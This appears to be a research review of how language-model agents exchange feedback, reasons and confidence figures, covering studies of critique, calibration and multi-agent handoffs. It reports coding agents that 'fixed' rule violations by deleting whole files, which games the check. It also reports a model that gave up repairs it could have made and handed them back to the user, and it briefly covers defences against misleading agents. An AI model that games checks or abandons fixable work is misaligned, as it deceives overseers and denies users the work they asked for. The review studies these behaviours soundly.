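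None of the obvious explanations accounted for when feedback helped. A model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to the words of its first answer, did not predict whether feedback would help. Jiang and colleagues tested familiarity using PopQA, which records how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and things in its questions, and found no consistent relation between popularity and improvement. The number of reasoning steps in a problem also made little difference. The questions that models kept getting wrong differed from model to model.

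They also tried two remedies. Making the solver's output more random with each attempt produced more varied answers but barely improved accuracy. The second remedy worked better. It generated 25 answers at a time, discarded any the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random, but every task still fell short of its target. This remedy is informative because the software, not the model, kept the solver from repeating answers the grader had rejected.

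The experiment sent only wrong answers back to the solver, so accuracy could never fall and harm could not be detected. It also included no false notes. A fellow reviewer doesn't have the answer key, so the receiver has good reason to reject some of its notes, and low uptake would be less of a fault. The solvers are also well behind current models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Feedback from users

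Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback, and measured how often they resolved the problem. In real conversations, user feedback raised the resolution rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

The smaller model gained 27 percentage points from feedback and the larger model gained 19, mainly because the smaller model had more failures to fix. Without feedback, the smaller model failed in 74% of cases and the larger in 30%. On balance, feedback fixed a little over a third of the smaller model's failures and nearly two-thirds of the larger model's, so by this measure the larger model made better use of it.

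The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. The judging model decided whether each new answer had addressed the user's feedback, which is closer to measuring whether the feedback was used than whether it helped. A model that never saw the feedback was bound to do worse by that standard. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

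Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a cleaner test (kappa was 0.81), in which they had a model insert errors into good answers to difficult questions. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model also wrote feedback at three levels of detail, simulating a user who knew exactly what was wrong.

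| What the improving model received | Resolved by Gemini 3 Flash | Resolved by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The same, with a statement that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The same, with a description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The same, with instructions for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The baseline is a good one because it already includes a request for a second look. For both models, about a third of the total gain came from the statement that something was wrong. The instructions for fixing the error made by far the biggest difference to the smaller model, accounting for nearly half of its gain. This is probably another reason feedback helps small models so much, since a model that can't work out a correction may still be able to copy one. A reviewer's note about the bridge that includes the year 1937 would help a weak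 receiver in the same way, provided the reviewer is right.

An experiment that asks a judge model which revision is better could miss a real benefit from feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the inserted error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected revision in only 54.6% of cases when the larger model had written both, and in about 81% when the smaller model had. The researchers trace part of the failure to a preference for changes of style, and they also found that models judge badly on problems they cannot fix themselves. It is safer to check whether the inserted error, such as a wrong year, is still in the text.

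### A placebo test with program errors

None of these studies used an empty note, but İşcan (2026) did in *Form, Not Content?*, an experiment on very small models that write computer programs. The feedback came from running the programs, not from a reviewer. İşcan fixed the analysis rules in advance and gave the models four more attempts at each of 40 hard cases they had kept failing. With a message based on actual errors, the models produced at least one program that passed the visible tests in 10 cases. With a placebo that kept the message's layout but removed its useful content, they did so in 12.

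İşcan also trained the models on the errors instead of describing them in the prompt. The models succeeded in 8 cases after training on real errors, the same as with no intervention, and in 10 after training on errors matched to the wrong tasks.

The experiment shows that a retry can succeed just as often without the information that supposedly guided it, so any study that reports success after feedback should include a placebo. It doesn't prove that content is irrelevant. İşcan explicitly declines to claim that the real messages and the placebos were equivalent, and the sample is too small to support that claim. Depending on how much the 12 cases and the 10 overlap, McNemar's z for the difference could be between about 0.4 and 1.4, which is compatible with no effect and with a modest one in either direction. The models may also have been too weak to use an accurate error report, since they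 had at most 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for Qwen3-8B.

### Messages from one agent to another

Kim and colleagues tested a setup closer to a review pipeline, in which the critic is a language model with no answer key. The critic comments on a piece of writing, and a second model revises it. In one comparison, they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the draft and reviser the same. A judging model rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but the revisers didn't reliably follow those comments more closely or produce better revisions, and sometimes followed them less closely.

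In the other comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the draft and the critique fixed and used a larger reviser, which followed the comments more closely and improved the draft more. The extra improvement is weak evidence that the reviser used the critique, since a larger model might have improved the draft without any comments, but the closer adherence agrees with the pattern in the user-feedback study. For a developer who can use only one strong model, these results favour making it the reviser.

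Other experiments between agents test how they share facts rather than critique. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents decisions that required them to pool what they knew. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all share favour a wrong option, but each agent also has one crucial fact of its own, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

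Li and colleagues then tested whether the groups were failing to share the facts or failing to use them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in sharing them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with accuracy reaching 46.7% on three of the tasks. This supports building disclosure into the message format, for example with a required evidence field, rather than relying on the reviewer to volunteer evidence.

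A model can receive a complete message and still use it incorrectly. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, sent a model a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code and asked it to look up one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when given eight times as much space for reasoning. This kind of failure should be rarer in review, because a short note in plain English is much easier to read than a coded table. But a developer who finds that a receiver is ignoring long notes could try giving it more room to reason before concluding that the notes are useless.

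These results are hard to apply to critique mainly because the agents had no reason to doubt what they received. Every fact in Li and colleagues' tasks was true, whereas a reviewer who claims that the receiver's text is wrong may be mistaken. One of their experiments did include criticism. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and two Gemini models also improved to over 70%. Because the agents shared facts and objections together, it is unclear how much the objections contributed, if anything. Running the same exchange with the facts alone would measure their effect.

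## Does passing the reason make a difference?

Passing a reason along with a judgment makes the judgment much more influential on the next agent, but doesn't always improve the result. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three agents judge whether 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office, and varied what each agent passed to the next.

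### Thirty-two recall votes

The officials, 31 legislators and one mayor, were targets of recall campaigns in 2025. Every agent read the same Wikipedia passages and 7,108 posts from the officials' Facebook pages, then gave a stance from −3 (strongly oppose recall) to +3 (strongly support it), a confidence figure and a short reason. Hsu and colleagues rescaled the stances to run from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale is about 0.33. They built the chains from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using all six orders of the three models and three chains that each repeated a single model.

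The researchers showed the first agent ten real comments from the social network Threads, mostly in favour of recall, to create an influence they could trace. The comments moved it 0.171 towards recall, compared with a matched run without them. The second and third agents received only the previous agent's output, not the comments, with an instruction to treat that output as a reference and form their own judgment. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, less than half the first agent's shift.

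Hsu and colleagues then removed parts of the message. When it included the stance, confidence and reason, the second and third agents drifted 0.097 towards recall from the stance they took on the evidence alone. Without the reason, the drift was 0.021, about a fifth as large. With the reason but no numbers, it was 0.067, about 70% as large. All these effects are small, since even 0.097 is less than a third of a step on the seven-point scale.

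The two reduced messages had no matched runs without the comments, so some of their drift could come from receiving any message. Hsu and colleagues had both measures for the full message, and the two nearly agree (0.097 and 0.091). This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out such an effect for the reduced messages.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a similar pattern with small open models. They took messages from a disagreeing agent and removed either the final answer or the reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds that the receiver would give the sender's answer, rather than its own previous one, by about 1.8, while the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7.

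The recall study can't show whether the receivers' judgments improved, because a recall vote has no agreed correct answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured accuracy on 400 questions that require combining several facts. A verifying model received the evidence, a proposed answer and, in some runs, a rationale for that answer. Adding the original rationale raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on one of the three question sets and lowered it by one point on the other two.

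False rationales had a much larger effect. When Zhang and Wu inserted errors into the rationale, the verifier changed its verdict on whether the evidence supported the answer in 34% to 55% of cases if it was explicitly told to check the rationale, and in 10% to 22% if it wasn't. A changed verdict is often reasonable, since a bad argument should be rejected. But in an audit of 42 rationales with confirmed errors, the verifier had accepted 16.

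This result is discouraging for passing reasons, but the test gave reasons little room to help. The verifier already had all the evidence, so a correct rationale could only help it interpret that evidence. By contrast, a reviewer that has looked up the Golden Gate Bridge's construction date can give the receiver a fact it may not have.

### Re-anchoring

Receivers in the recall study sometimes changed the stance they were given. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the incoming stance differed from the one the receiver had reached from the evidence alone. The receiver kept the incoming stance in 58% of these cases and moved off it in 42%, including 22% in which it returned exactly to its own. On average, receivers moved 24% of the way from the incoming stance back to their own. For example, a receiver that would have chosen −1 on its own but inherited +2 would end up, on average, at about +1.3.

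Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring, because the receivers moved back towards their own reading of each case, not just towards neutral. The average correction grew more slowly than the disagreement, from 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart to 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. Receivers adopted the incoming stance 76% of the time when it came from a copy of the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different model. This favours using different models for successive reviews, although chains of mixed models didn't reduce the comments' influence significantly more than chains of one model.

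In review, re-anchoring probably protects a receiver from a bad note but also draws a receiver that has misread the evidence back to its misreading. It works only if the receiver has evidence to return to. Every agent in the recall chains had the full official evidence, whereas the third agent in Gosmar and Dahl's pipeline had only its training to judge from when deciding whether the Library of Avencord existed.

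The mechanism is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues inferred it from the receivers' final stances, and they didn't rule out that each model was drifting back to its usual stance across all cases. They also ran the experiment once, in one language and on one political topic.

### Bias in the reason

Including a reason makes a critique effective, but it also transmits bias. In the recall study, only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments. The agents that wrote the other 95.1% still moved 0.147 towards recall. Their reasons were more negative in tone, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the comments could also have led the agents to pick different facts from the official evidence, which a search for repeated claims wouldn't detect.

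A written reason can also imply a verdict, so removing the numerical stance doesn't remove the conclusion. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) took correct reasoning and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. With two of three model families, this made receivers abandon correct answers for the wrong one, even though the rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer. A bare stance had little effect in the recall study, so the surrounding reasoning may make a verdict more persuasive even when the verdict doesn't follow from it.

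A developer therefore can't remove the bias by deleting the score alone, and deleting the reason would also remove most of the influence of a good critique. Hsu and colleagues recommend marking which parts of a handoff are based on a source, but they didn't test this. In the bridge note, "construction began on 5 January 1933" is based on the Golden Gate Bridge District's page. The claim that the bridge couldn't have opened in 1932 is an inference from that statement, and a remark that the draft was careless would be opinion. Software could then use these labels to check the first statement against the page and withhold the opinion.

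Source labels wouldn't show what the reviewer left out. A reviewer could cite only the facts on one side of a recall case, and each fact would pass the check. Labels might even make a one-sided selection more persuasive.

Another precaution is to have the receiver judge the reason and the text separately. Zhang and Wu tried this on 100 questions. When the rationale was false, the verifier still judged the answer supported in 84% to 90% of cases but judged the rationale faithful in only 11% to 12%. When they asked for a single overall judgment in the same response, that judgment followed the rationale, so the verifier could reject a correct answer because the reason given for it was bad.

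### Advice the receiver can follow

Accurate advice can still fail if the receiver has no way to follow it. Xu and Wu (2026) studied this problem in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They looked at error messages from software tools that agents call through a standard named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many of the messages were written for human developers, who can open a terminal or sign in on a web page.

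Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a particular tool call, made the call fail, and returned one of six messages. The agents were five OpenAI models that could only call the tools supplied with the task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents recovered, averaged over the models, for three of the seven kinds of failure.

| Message | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
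|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause alone | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| Cause and a correct but general step | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Cause and a correct step naming the tool | 84 | 53 | 88 |
| Cause and a step using an available tool wrongly | 81 | 0 | 66 |
| Cause and a step the agent cannot carry out | 45 | 0 | 8 |

When credentials expired, an agent only had to log in again with details it had used earlier and repeat the call. Adding a terminal command to the message nearly halved the recovery rate, because many agents stopped when they couldn't run the command. When agents hit a rate limit, they almost never recovered if the message said "Wait before retrying.", but they recovered 88% of the time if it named the call to repeat. This comparison favors the specific wording because the simulated service accepted a repeated call immediately, and a real one might not.

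The wording made almost no difference for the other four kinds of failure, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format, where the agent could see the mistake in its own call. A reviser that can see the error in the text probably doesn't need a reason either.

The terminal command did the most damage to GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, whose recovery rate fell by 69 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol lost 39 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 35 and GPT-5.5 lost 18. Astra recovered in 75% of runs with the cause alone and 6% with the command. In 48 of its 68 failed runs with the command, it left the repair to the user, although its available tools included one for logging in. Xu and Wu call this literal compliance, meaning that the model treats the written step as the repair and, if it can't carry out that step, gives up a repair it could have made.

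Xu and Wu cite a warning in OpenAI's guidance that Astra can take written boundaries too seriously and come back for review too soon. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Capability alone can't explain the losses, because GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, lost 26 points, more than GPT-5.5 did.

A reviewer with a browser might similarly write "Check the opening date on the District's website" to a reviser without one. "Change 1932 to 1937" is safer, because any reviser can do it. A developer who can't control the reviewer could filter its notes. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete the suggested steps, which brought recovery from expired credentials back up to 82%. But filtering works only where agents can work out the repair from the cause. When a permission was missing, agents given only the cause never recovered.

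The wrong but available step did surprisingly little harm, perhaps because agents could see from later tool responses that the problem remained. A reviser that changes a correct date to a wrong one gets no such feedback.

### What a summary leaves out

A short summary can also be accurate but useless. Chu and Shen give an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If the connectors are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50% chance that they match, whichever connector it has seen. The agents can't work out from these reports whether the customer got the right connector, but they can if they share the connectors' names.

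Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the uncertainty that remains after the reports with the uncertainty that remains after the facts:

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, P is their reported probabilities, U is their private facts, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the connector example, the facts remove all the uncertainty but the reports leave one bit, so the loss is all the information there was to learn. In a harder version that included capacity and temperature ratings, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

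When three sensors made independent errors about the same machine, their reported probabilities were enough to recover the exact joint answer. But reports can lose information when facts matter only in combination. Suppose a draft says that a bridge took more than four years to build. One reviewer knows that construction began in January 1933, and another knows that the bridge opened in May 1937. If both write "could not confirm the construction time", the reviser learns nothing, but could have confirmed the sentence if they had passed on the two dates.

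Chu and Shen tested probabilities and lists of facts, not prose, so nobody knows how much a typical 30-word summary loses. A summary that includes the crucial fact may lose nothing that matters, but the reviewer has to guess which fact is crucial. Letting the receiver ask can help. In a lookup task with a 64-token limit on messages, agents answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the sender had to guess which table entries to send, and all 100 when the receiver first named the entry it needed. The advantage disappeared when a more compact code let the whole table fit in the message.

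### Short notes and specific ones

The closest comparison of short and long critiques comes from machine translation. In *Feedback as an Interface*, seven open models revised their translations of parliamentary speeches after receiving either a short or a detailed version of the same comment. The short version led to better translations in all 42 combinations of model and language direction. On an automatic quality measure, translations averaged 83.30 with the short version and 80.67 with the detailed one.

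However, the short comments mostly just made revision less harmful. The original translations averaged 83.46 on the full set, slightly above the revisions made with short comments. On a smaller sample, asking for a second attempt without any comment raised the score by 0.39. The critics saw only the source sentence and the translation, so the extra detail in their comments added no new evidence. A reason that gave the translator a missing fact might have helped more.

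The study doesn't establish why detail hurt. It didn't compare more and less detailed versions of equal length, which would have separated the effect of detail from that of word count. Within each version, longer comments did no worse than shorter ones, so length alone is probably not the cause. The detail may have led the translator to change phrases that were already good.

A suggested fix appears to be the most valuable detail, at least in software. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 65 complete bug reports. Removing the suggested fix multiplied the odds of a successful repair by 0.65, which would reduce an even chance to about 39%. Removing the location multiplied them by 0.78, a drop that wasn't statistically significant, though the fix may often have revealed the location anyway. In the user-feedback experiment by Don-Yehiya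 and colleagues, the smaller model also gained most from being told the fix.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in reasoning but did better on all five tasks when told where the mistake was. Current models are better at finding errors, so giving the location alone probably helps less now.

A fix should also specify what to preserve. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), findings that located each rule violation and stated a repair goal raised the repair rate of three coding agents by 43 to 48 percentage points. But the agents sometimes removed a violation by deleting the whole file. Without a check for this, one agent's deletions rose from 2 to 29 in 125 runs. A reviser could likewise respond to a note about the bridge's opening year by deleting the sentence.

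### Thirty words or two hundred

No published test appears to have compared Gosmar and Dahl's 30-word summary, their 200-word reason and the two together. In the recall study, removing the reason cut the drift by nearly four-fifths, but that left only two numbers in the message. Dropping the 200-word field would probably have a much smaller effect, because the 30-word summary is prose and can contain an argument.

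The translation study is a better guide to length. Its printed example of a short comment is 26 words long and its detailed version about 100, so they would fit the two whisper fields. The short one still identifies both mistranslated phrases and gives their correct meanings. The best use of 30 words is therefore probably to give the location, the decisive fact and the fix:

> "Opened in 1932" is wrong: construction began in January 1933 (Golden Gate Bridge District). Change 1932 to 1937 and keep the sentence.

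This takes 22 words, and a reviser can act on it without a browser. No experiment has tested whether citing the source improves the result once the fact and the fix are included. The 200-word field would still be useful where the evidence conflicts. To choose between the bridge's two opening days, for example, a reviser needs both dates and what happened on each.

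## How is confidence encoded, and does the receiver act on it?

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can learn to act on another model's confidence. But when the receiver could check the work itself, as a reviewer usually can, an accurate confidence figure added little and a meaningless one did harm. An untrained receiver may hardly respond to a figure at all. In the recall study, a stance and a confidence figure had little effect unless a reason came with them.

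### Five ways to express a doubt

A reviewer can put its confidence into words or numbers, or software can extract it from the calculations behind the model's output.

| Encoding | How the sender produces it | What it loses | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, such as "60%" | The model writes it as text | The reason for the doubt | Any model, program or person |
| Words, such as "probably wrong" | The model writes them as text | The reason and the exact level | Any model or person, though they may disagree about the meaning |
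| Token-probability score | Software combines the probabilities the model gave its own tokens | The reason, and the difference between doubt about a fact and doubt about a phrasing | A program, or a model that knows the scale |
| Rival possibilities with reasons | The model writes them out | The exact level, and any possibility the model omits | Any model or person, but not a simple program |
| Internal representation | Software copies part of the model's internal state | Probably the least | Only a compatible model |

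The first two encodings are ordinary generated text, so a model that writes "60%" may be right far more or far less often than that. Words can also be interpreted differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on how agents should communicate uncertainty, that developers would need to align words like "perhaps" with what people take them to mean. Two models might also interpret "perhaps" differently.

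A token-probability score avoids asking the model anything. The simplest version adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token it wrote:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text and yₜ is its t-th token. A total closer to zero means higher confidence. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway, but it measures confidence in a particular wording. A model that gives one year a high probability but splits that probability between "opened in 1937" and "was opened in 1937" will get a lower score, even though both phrases give the same year. Longer texts also tend to score lower.

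*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores can become less reliable when a group of agents produces the answer, even if the group is more accurate than a single model. Its remedy averages the scores of every message in the run and gives less weight to revisions that relied on less confident agents. With this method, a right answer outranked a wrong one about 74% of the time, up from about 62% with the simple score. The new score is calculated after the run and the agents never see it, so it can help users spot doubtful answers but can't help agents improve them.

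A list of rival possibilities is the most informative of the readable encodings. For the bridge, the list might be "27 May 1937 if the draft means pedestrians, 28 May if it means cars". The receiver then knows what to look for in the draft, which it couldn't learn from "60%". Kirchhof and colleagues want such lists to be as short as possible while still covering every likely answer. They warn that a model might reproduce a list common in its training data, even if the list doesn't match the model's actual uncertainty. They prefer numbers when the receiver is an automated system, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold. A review pipeline contains both a model that can read the list and software that can use the number.

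### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration applies at every confidence level, so the claims that a calibrated reviewer makes at 30% should be right 30% of the time.

The Brier score measures how far a set of confidence figures is from the outcomes:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. Suppose three reviewers raise the same five flags, four of which are right:

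| Confidence in the four right flags | Confidence in the wrong flag | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | (4 × 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16 |
| 90% | 40% | (4 × 0.01 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.04 |

The reviewer that gives every flag 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on these flags, but its figures can't help the receiver decide which flag to distrust. Researchers measure how well confidence figures separate right claims from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This reviewer has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while the reviewer that gives the wrong flag a lower figure than the rest has an AUROC of 1.

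Whether AUROC or calibration matters more depends on how the receiver uses the confidence figure. Xia and colleagues observe that ranking cases for inspection mainly requires a useful order, whereas a rule that triggers an action requires figures that are stable around its threshold. A reviser with time to check only ten of forty flags therefore needs a good AUROC, while a program that deletes any sentence flagged at over 90% confidence also needs good calibration.

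Brier scores also depend on how often the reviewer is right, even when its confidence is calibrated. A reviewer that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. A fair benchmark is therefore p(1 − p), the score a reviewer would get by always stating its own accuracy, p.

### What a rational receiver should do

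Suppose 20% of texts contain an error, and a reviewer flags 60% of the faulty texts and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 texts, it flags 120 of the 200 faulty ones and 80 of the 800 sound ones. A flag therefore raises the probability of an error from 20% to 60%, because 120 of the 200 flagged texts are faulty. Without a flag, the probability falls to 10%, because 80 of the 800 unflagged texts are faulty.

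The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = (20 / 80) × (60 / 10) = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 60%. The factor of 6 measures the strength of the evidence, since the reviewer is six times as likely to flag a faulty text as a sound one.

The receiver's next step should depend on how bad a missed error is compared with the effort of a check. If leaving an error in the text is as bad as doing six extra checks, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error is above one in six, so the receiver should check the flagged texts and skip the rest. Assuming that a check always finds the error, this means 200 checks and 80 missed errors, which is equivalent to 680 checks in total. Checking every text would take 1,000. Changing a flagged text without a check is much riskier, because 40% of the flags are wrong.

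Suppose a second reviewer of the same quality flags the same text. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the receiver can multiply by 6 again, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second reviewer flags exactly the same texts as the first, the probability stays at 60%. A receiver that multiplies anyway will be 90% sure of an objection that is wrong 40% of the time, and may well change a sound text without checking it.

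Real reviewers will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that, among the texts the first reviewer has flagged, the second flags 80% of the faulty ones and 50% of the sound ones. Its flag multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.6, to 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. A developer can estimate these rates by running both reviewers on texts with known errors. The receiver can't work them out from the two notes, but it would help to know whether the second reviewer read the first one's note before writing its own.

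A receiver can also count the base rate twice, by lowering a reviewer's stated confidence because errors are rare. If only 20% of texts contain errors, a calibrated reviewer's "60%" already accounts for that, so a receiver with no evidence of its own should use the figure unchanged. However, the figure applies only to similar texts. If a better writer makes errors in only 5% of texts, the same reviewer's flag implies a 24% chance of an error, and a reviewer that still writes "60%" is badly overconfident.

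### Training the sender and the receiver

Early systems shared confidence between agents without training models to produce or use it. ReConcile (2024) weighted each agent's vote by its reported confidence, and DebUnc (2025) put uncertainty figures into the prompts of debating agents. According to Fan and colleagues, researchers have found such untrained signals unreliable.

Their own method, MASCAL, trains both ends of the handoff. The sender writes its answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, then a token for either high or low confidence. Software calculates the confidence figure from the difference between the model's raw scores for these two tokens:

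c = σ(z_high − z_low)

The function σ converts the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 in favour of "high" gives 88%.

The developers train the sender with one reward for correct answers and another for analyses that lead to a confidence figure close to the outcome. A third training signal adjusts the confidence figure directly. They then freeze the sender and train the receiver on the sender's own reports, including uncertain and wrong ones.

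Fan and colleagues also train the receiver with what they call confidence-aware weighting. They take a response the receiver has written, hide the sender's confidence figure, and recalculate the probability of each token. If a token's probability changes a lot, the receiver was relying on the figure at that point, perhaps to decide whether to search again. Training then gives that token more weight, so the receiver learns most from the decisions where the figure mattered.

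Fan and colleagues tested copies of one small model, Qwen3-8B, in four scenarios. In a sequential handoff, one agent answers part of a question using a Wikipedia search, and the next finishes the question with up to two more searches. In report fusion, two agents answer the same part of a question, and a third uses both reports. In the two review scenarios, one agent solves a logic or mathematics problem, and another checks the solution and keeps or corrects the answer.

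MASCAL was the most accurate method in all four, beating the strongest of eight baselines by 2.7 to 8.5 percentage points. The baselines included single agents, teams that did not share confidence, and two systems that did. The table shows accuracy in percent as Fan and colleagues added each part of MASCAL, then altered the sender's confidence figure in the finished system.

| Configuration | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Mathematics review |
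|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained on the task | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Team trained on the task, no confidence | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| With calibration training, figure not sent | 53.3 | 56.2 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| With the figure sent | 55.5 | 57.3 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| With weighting (full MASCAL) | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Full MASCAL, figure marked unavailable | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
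| Full MASCAL, figure replaced at random | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

Sending the confidence figure was the least productive step in most scenarios. It added about 2 points in handoff and mathematics, 1 in fusion and almost nothing in logic. In handoff, calibration training had already added more than that before any agent saw another's confidence. Teaching the receiver to use the figure then added between 2.7 and 4.2 points in every scenario except mathematics. The gain from each step would probably have been somewhat different if the researchers had added the steps in another order, but a developer who only attaches a confidence figure to each message shouldn't expect the full gain.

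Hiding the confidence figure from the finished system lowered its score by 9 points in the handoff scenario, so the receiver was relying on it. But that drop overstates the figure's value, because a receiver trained to depend on it will do worse without it. A calibrated team that had never shared confidence scored 53.3%, which is 5.7 points below the full system, and this gap is a better estimate of the gain from sharing and using confidence.

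The confidence figure mattered much less in the review scenarios, which are the closest to passing critique. Hiding it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in logic and 1.3 in mathematics. The reviewer could see the whole solution and judge the reasoning directly, whereas an agent that receives an answer from another agent's search has less information to judge it by. In logic, the system with the figure hidden was more accurate than one that received the figure but had no weighting. The weighting therefore seems to have improved the reviewer in a way that hardly depends on the figure.

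Random confidence figures did much more harm than missing ones, lowering scores by 2.7 points in logic and 5.6 in mathematics. The reviewer must therefore have given the figures some weight against its own reading of the solution. A badly trained figure can have a similar effect. When Fan and colleagues removed the training signal that adjusts the figure directly, accuracy in fusion fell to 51.8%, below that of a team that shared no confidence.

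They also tried having the sender write its confidence as text. Even after calibration training, the written figures had an AUROC of 0.50 on logic problems, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two-token method reached 0.75 on the same problems. Many developers ask for a confidence field in the output, and this result is a good reason to test that field before relying on it.

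MASCAL's final answers were also much better calibrated. In the handoff scenario, the team trained only on the task had a Brier score of 0.450, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. MASCAL scored 0.195, better than the 0.242 it would have got by always saying 59%, its accuracy.

Fan and colleagues' claim that calibration remained stable in longer chains, on four-step questions, is only partly true. The Brier score of 0.174 looks good mainly because the system got only 20% of these questions right. Always giving 20% confidence would have scored better, at 0.161. The system's confidence values were off, but they still ranked answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.76, so a receiver could use them to decide what to check first.

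Sending the least confident fifth of answers back for another search raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points in both search scenarios. Rechecking a random fifth made almost no difference. It slightly lowered accuracy in the handoff scenario, because another search can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

These results don't apply directly to critique, because the confidence figure always described the sender's own answer, whereas in a critique handoff it would describe the sender's objection to somebody else's text. The same training could probably work for objections if the developer had enough texts with known errors to mark each objection right or wrong. It would be harder for objections to tone or emphasis, which have no clear right answer. Fan and colleagues also used the same base model for every agent, so they didn't test whether one model can learn to interpret another's confidence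 figures.

Developers who can't train their models have less evidence to guide them. The most relevant baseline is probably ConfMAD, which calculates confidence from token probabilities and then corrects it statistically. Compared with an untrained team that shared no confidence, ConfMAD was about 3 to 6 points more accurate in three scenarios but 8 points less accurate in mathematics. ConfMAD was designed for debate and may differ from that team in other ways, so the differences in accuracy may not be due entirely to its confidence figures.

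### Labelling messages or blocking them

A system can also act on low confidence before the receiver reads the message. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) used token-level confidence to limit the influence of misleading agents. One method attached the confidence score to each message and told receivers to discount uncertain messages. The other blocked any message whose score was below a threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B, the defence raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 38.8% to 52.7% when some agents were misleading the group. The accuracy results don't separate the two methods, so it is unclear which works better.

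For critique, labelling is usually safer than blocking. Under the earlier example's assumptions, any flag with a probability above one in six deserves a check, and a blocking threshold of 50% would discard many of those flags. Blocking also leaves the receiver unable to tell whether nobody questioned an unflagged text or the system withheld the critique. Blocking makes more sense when the receiver ignores labels or there are too many flags to read.

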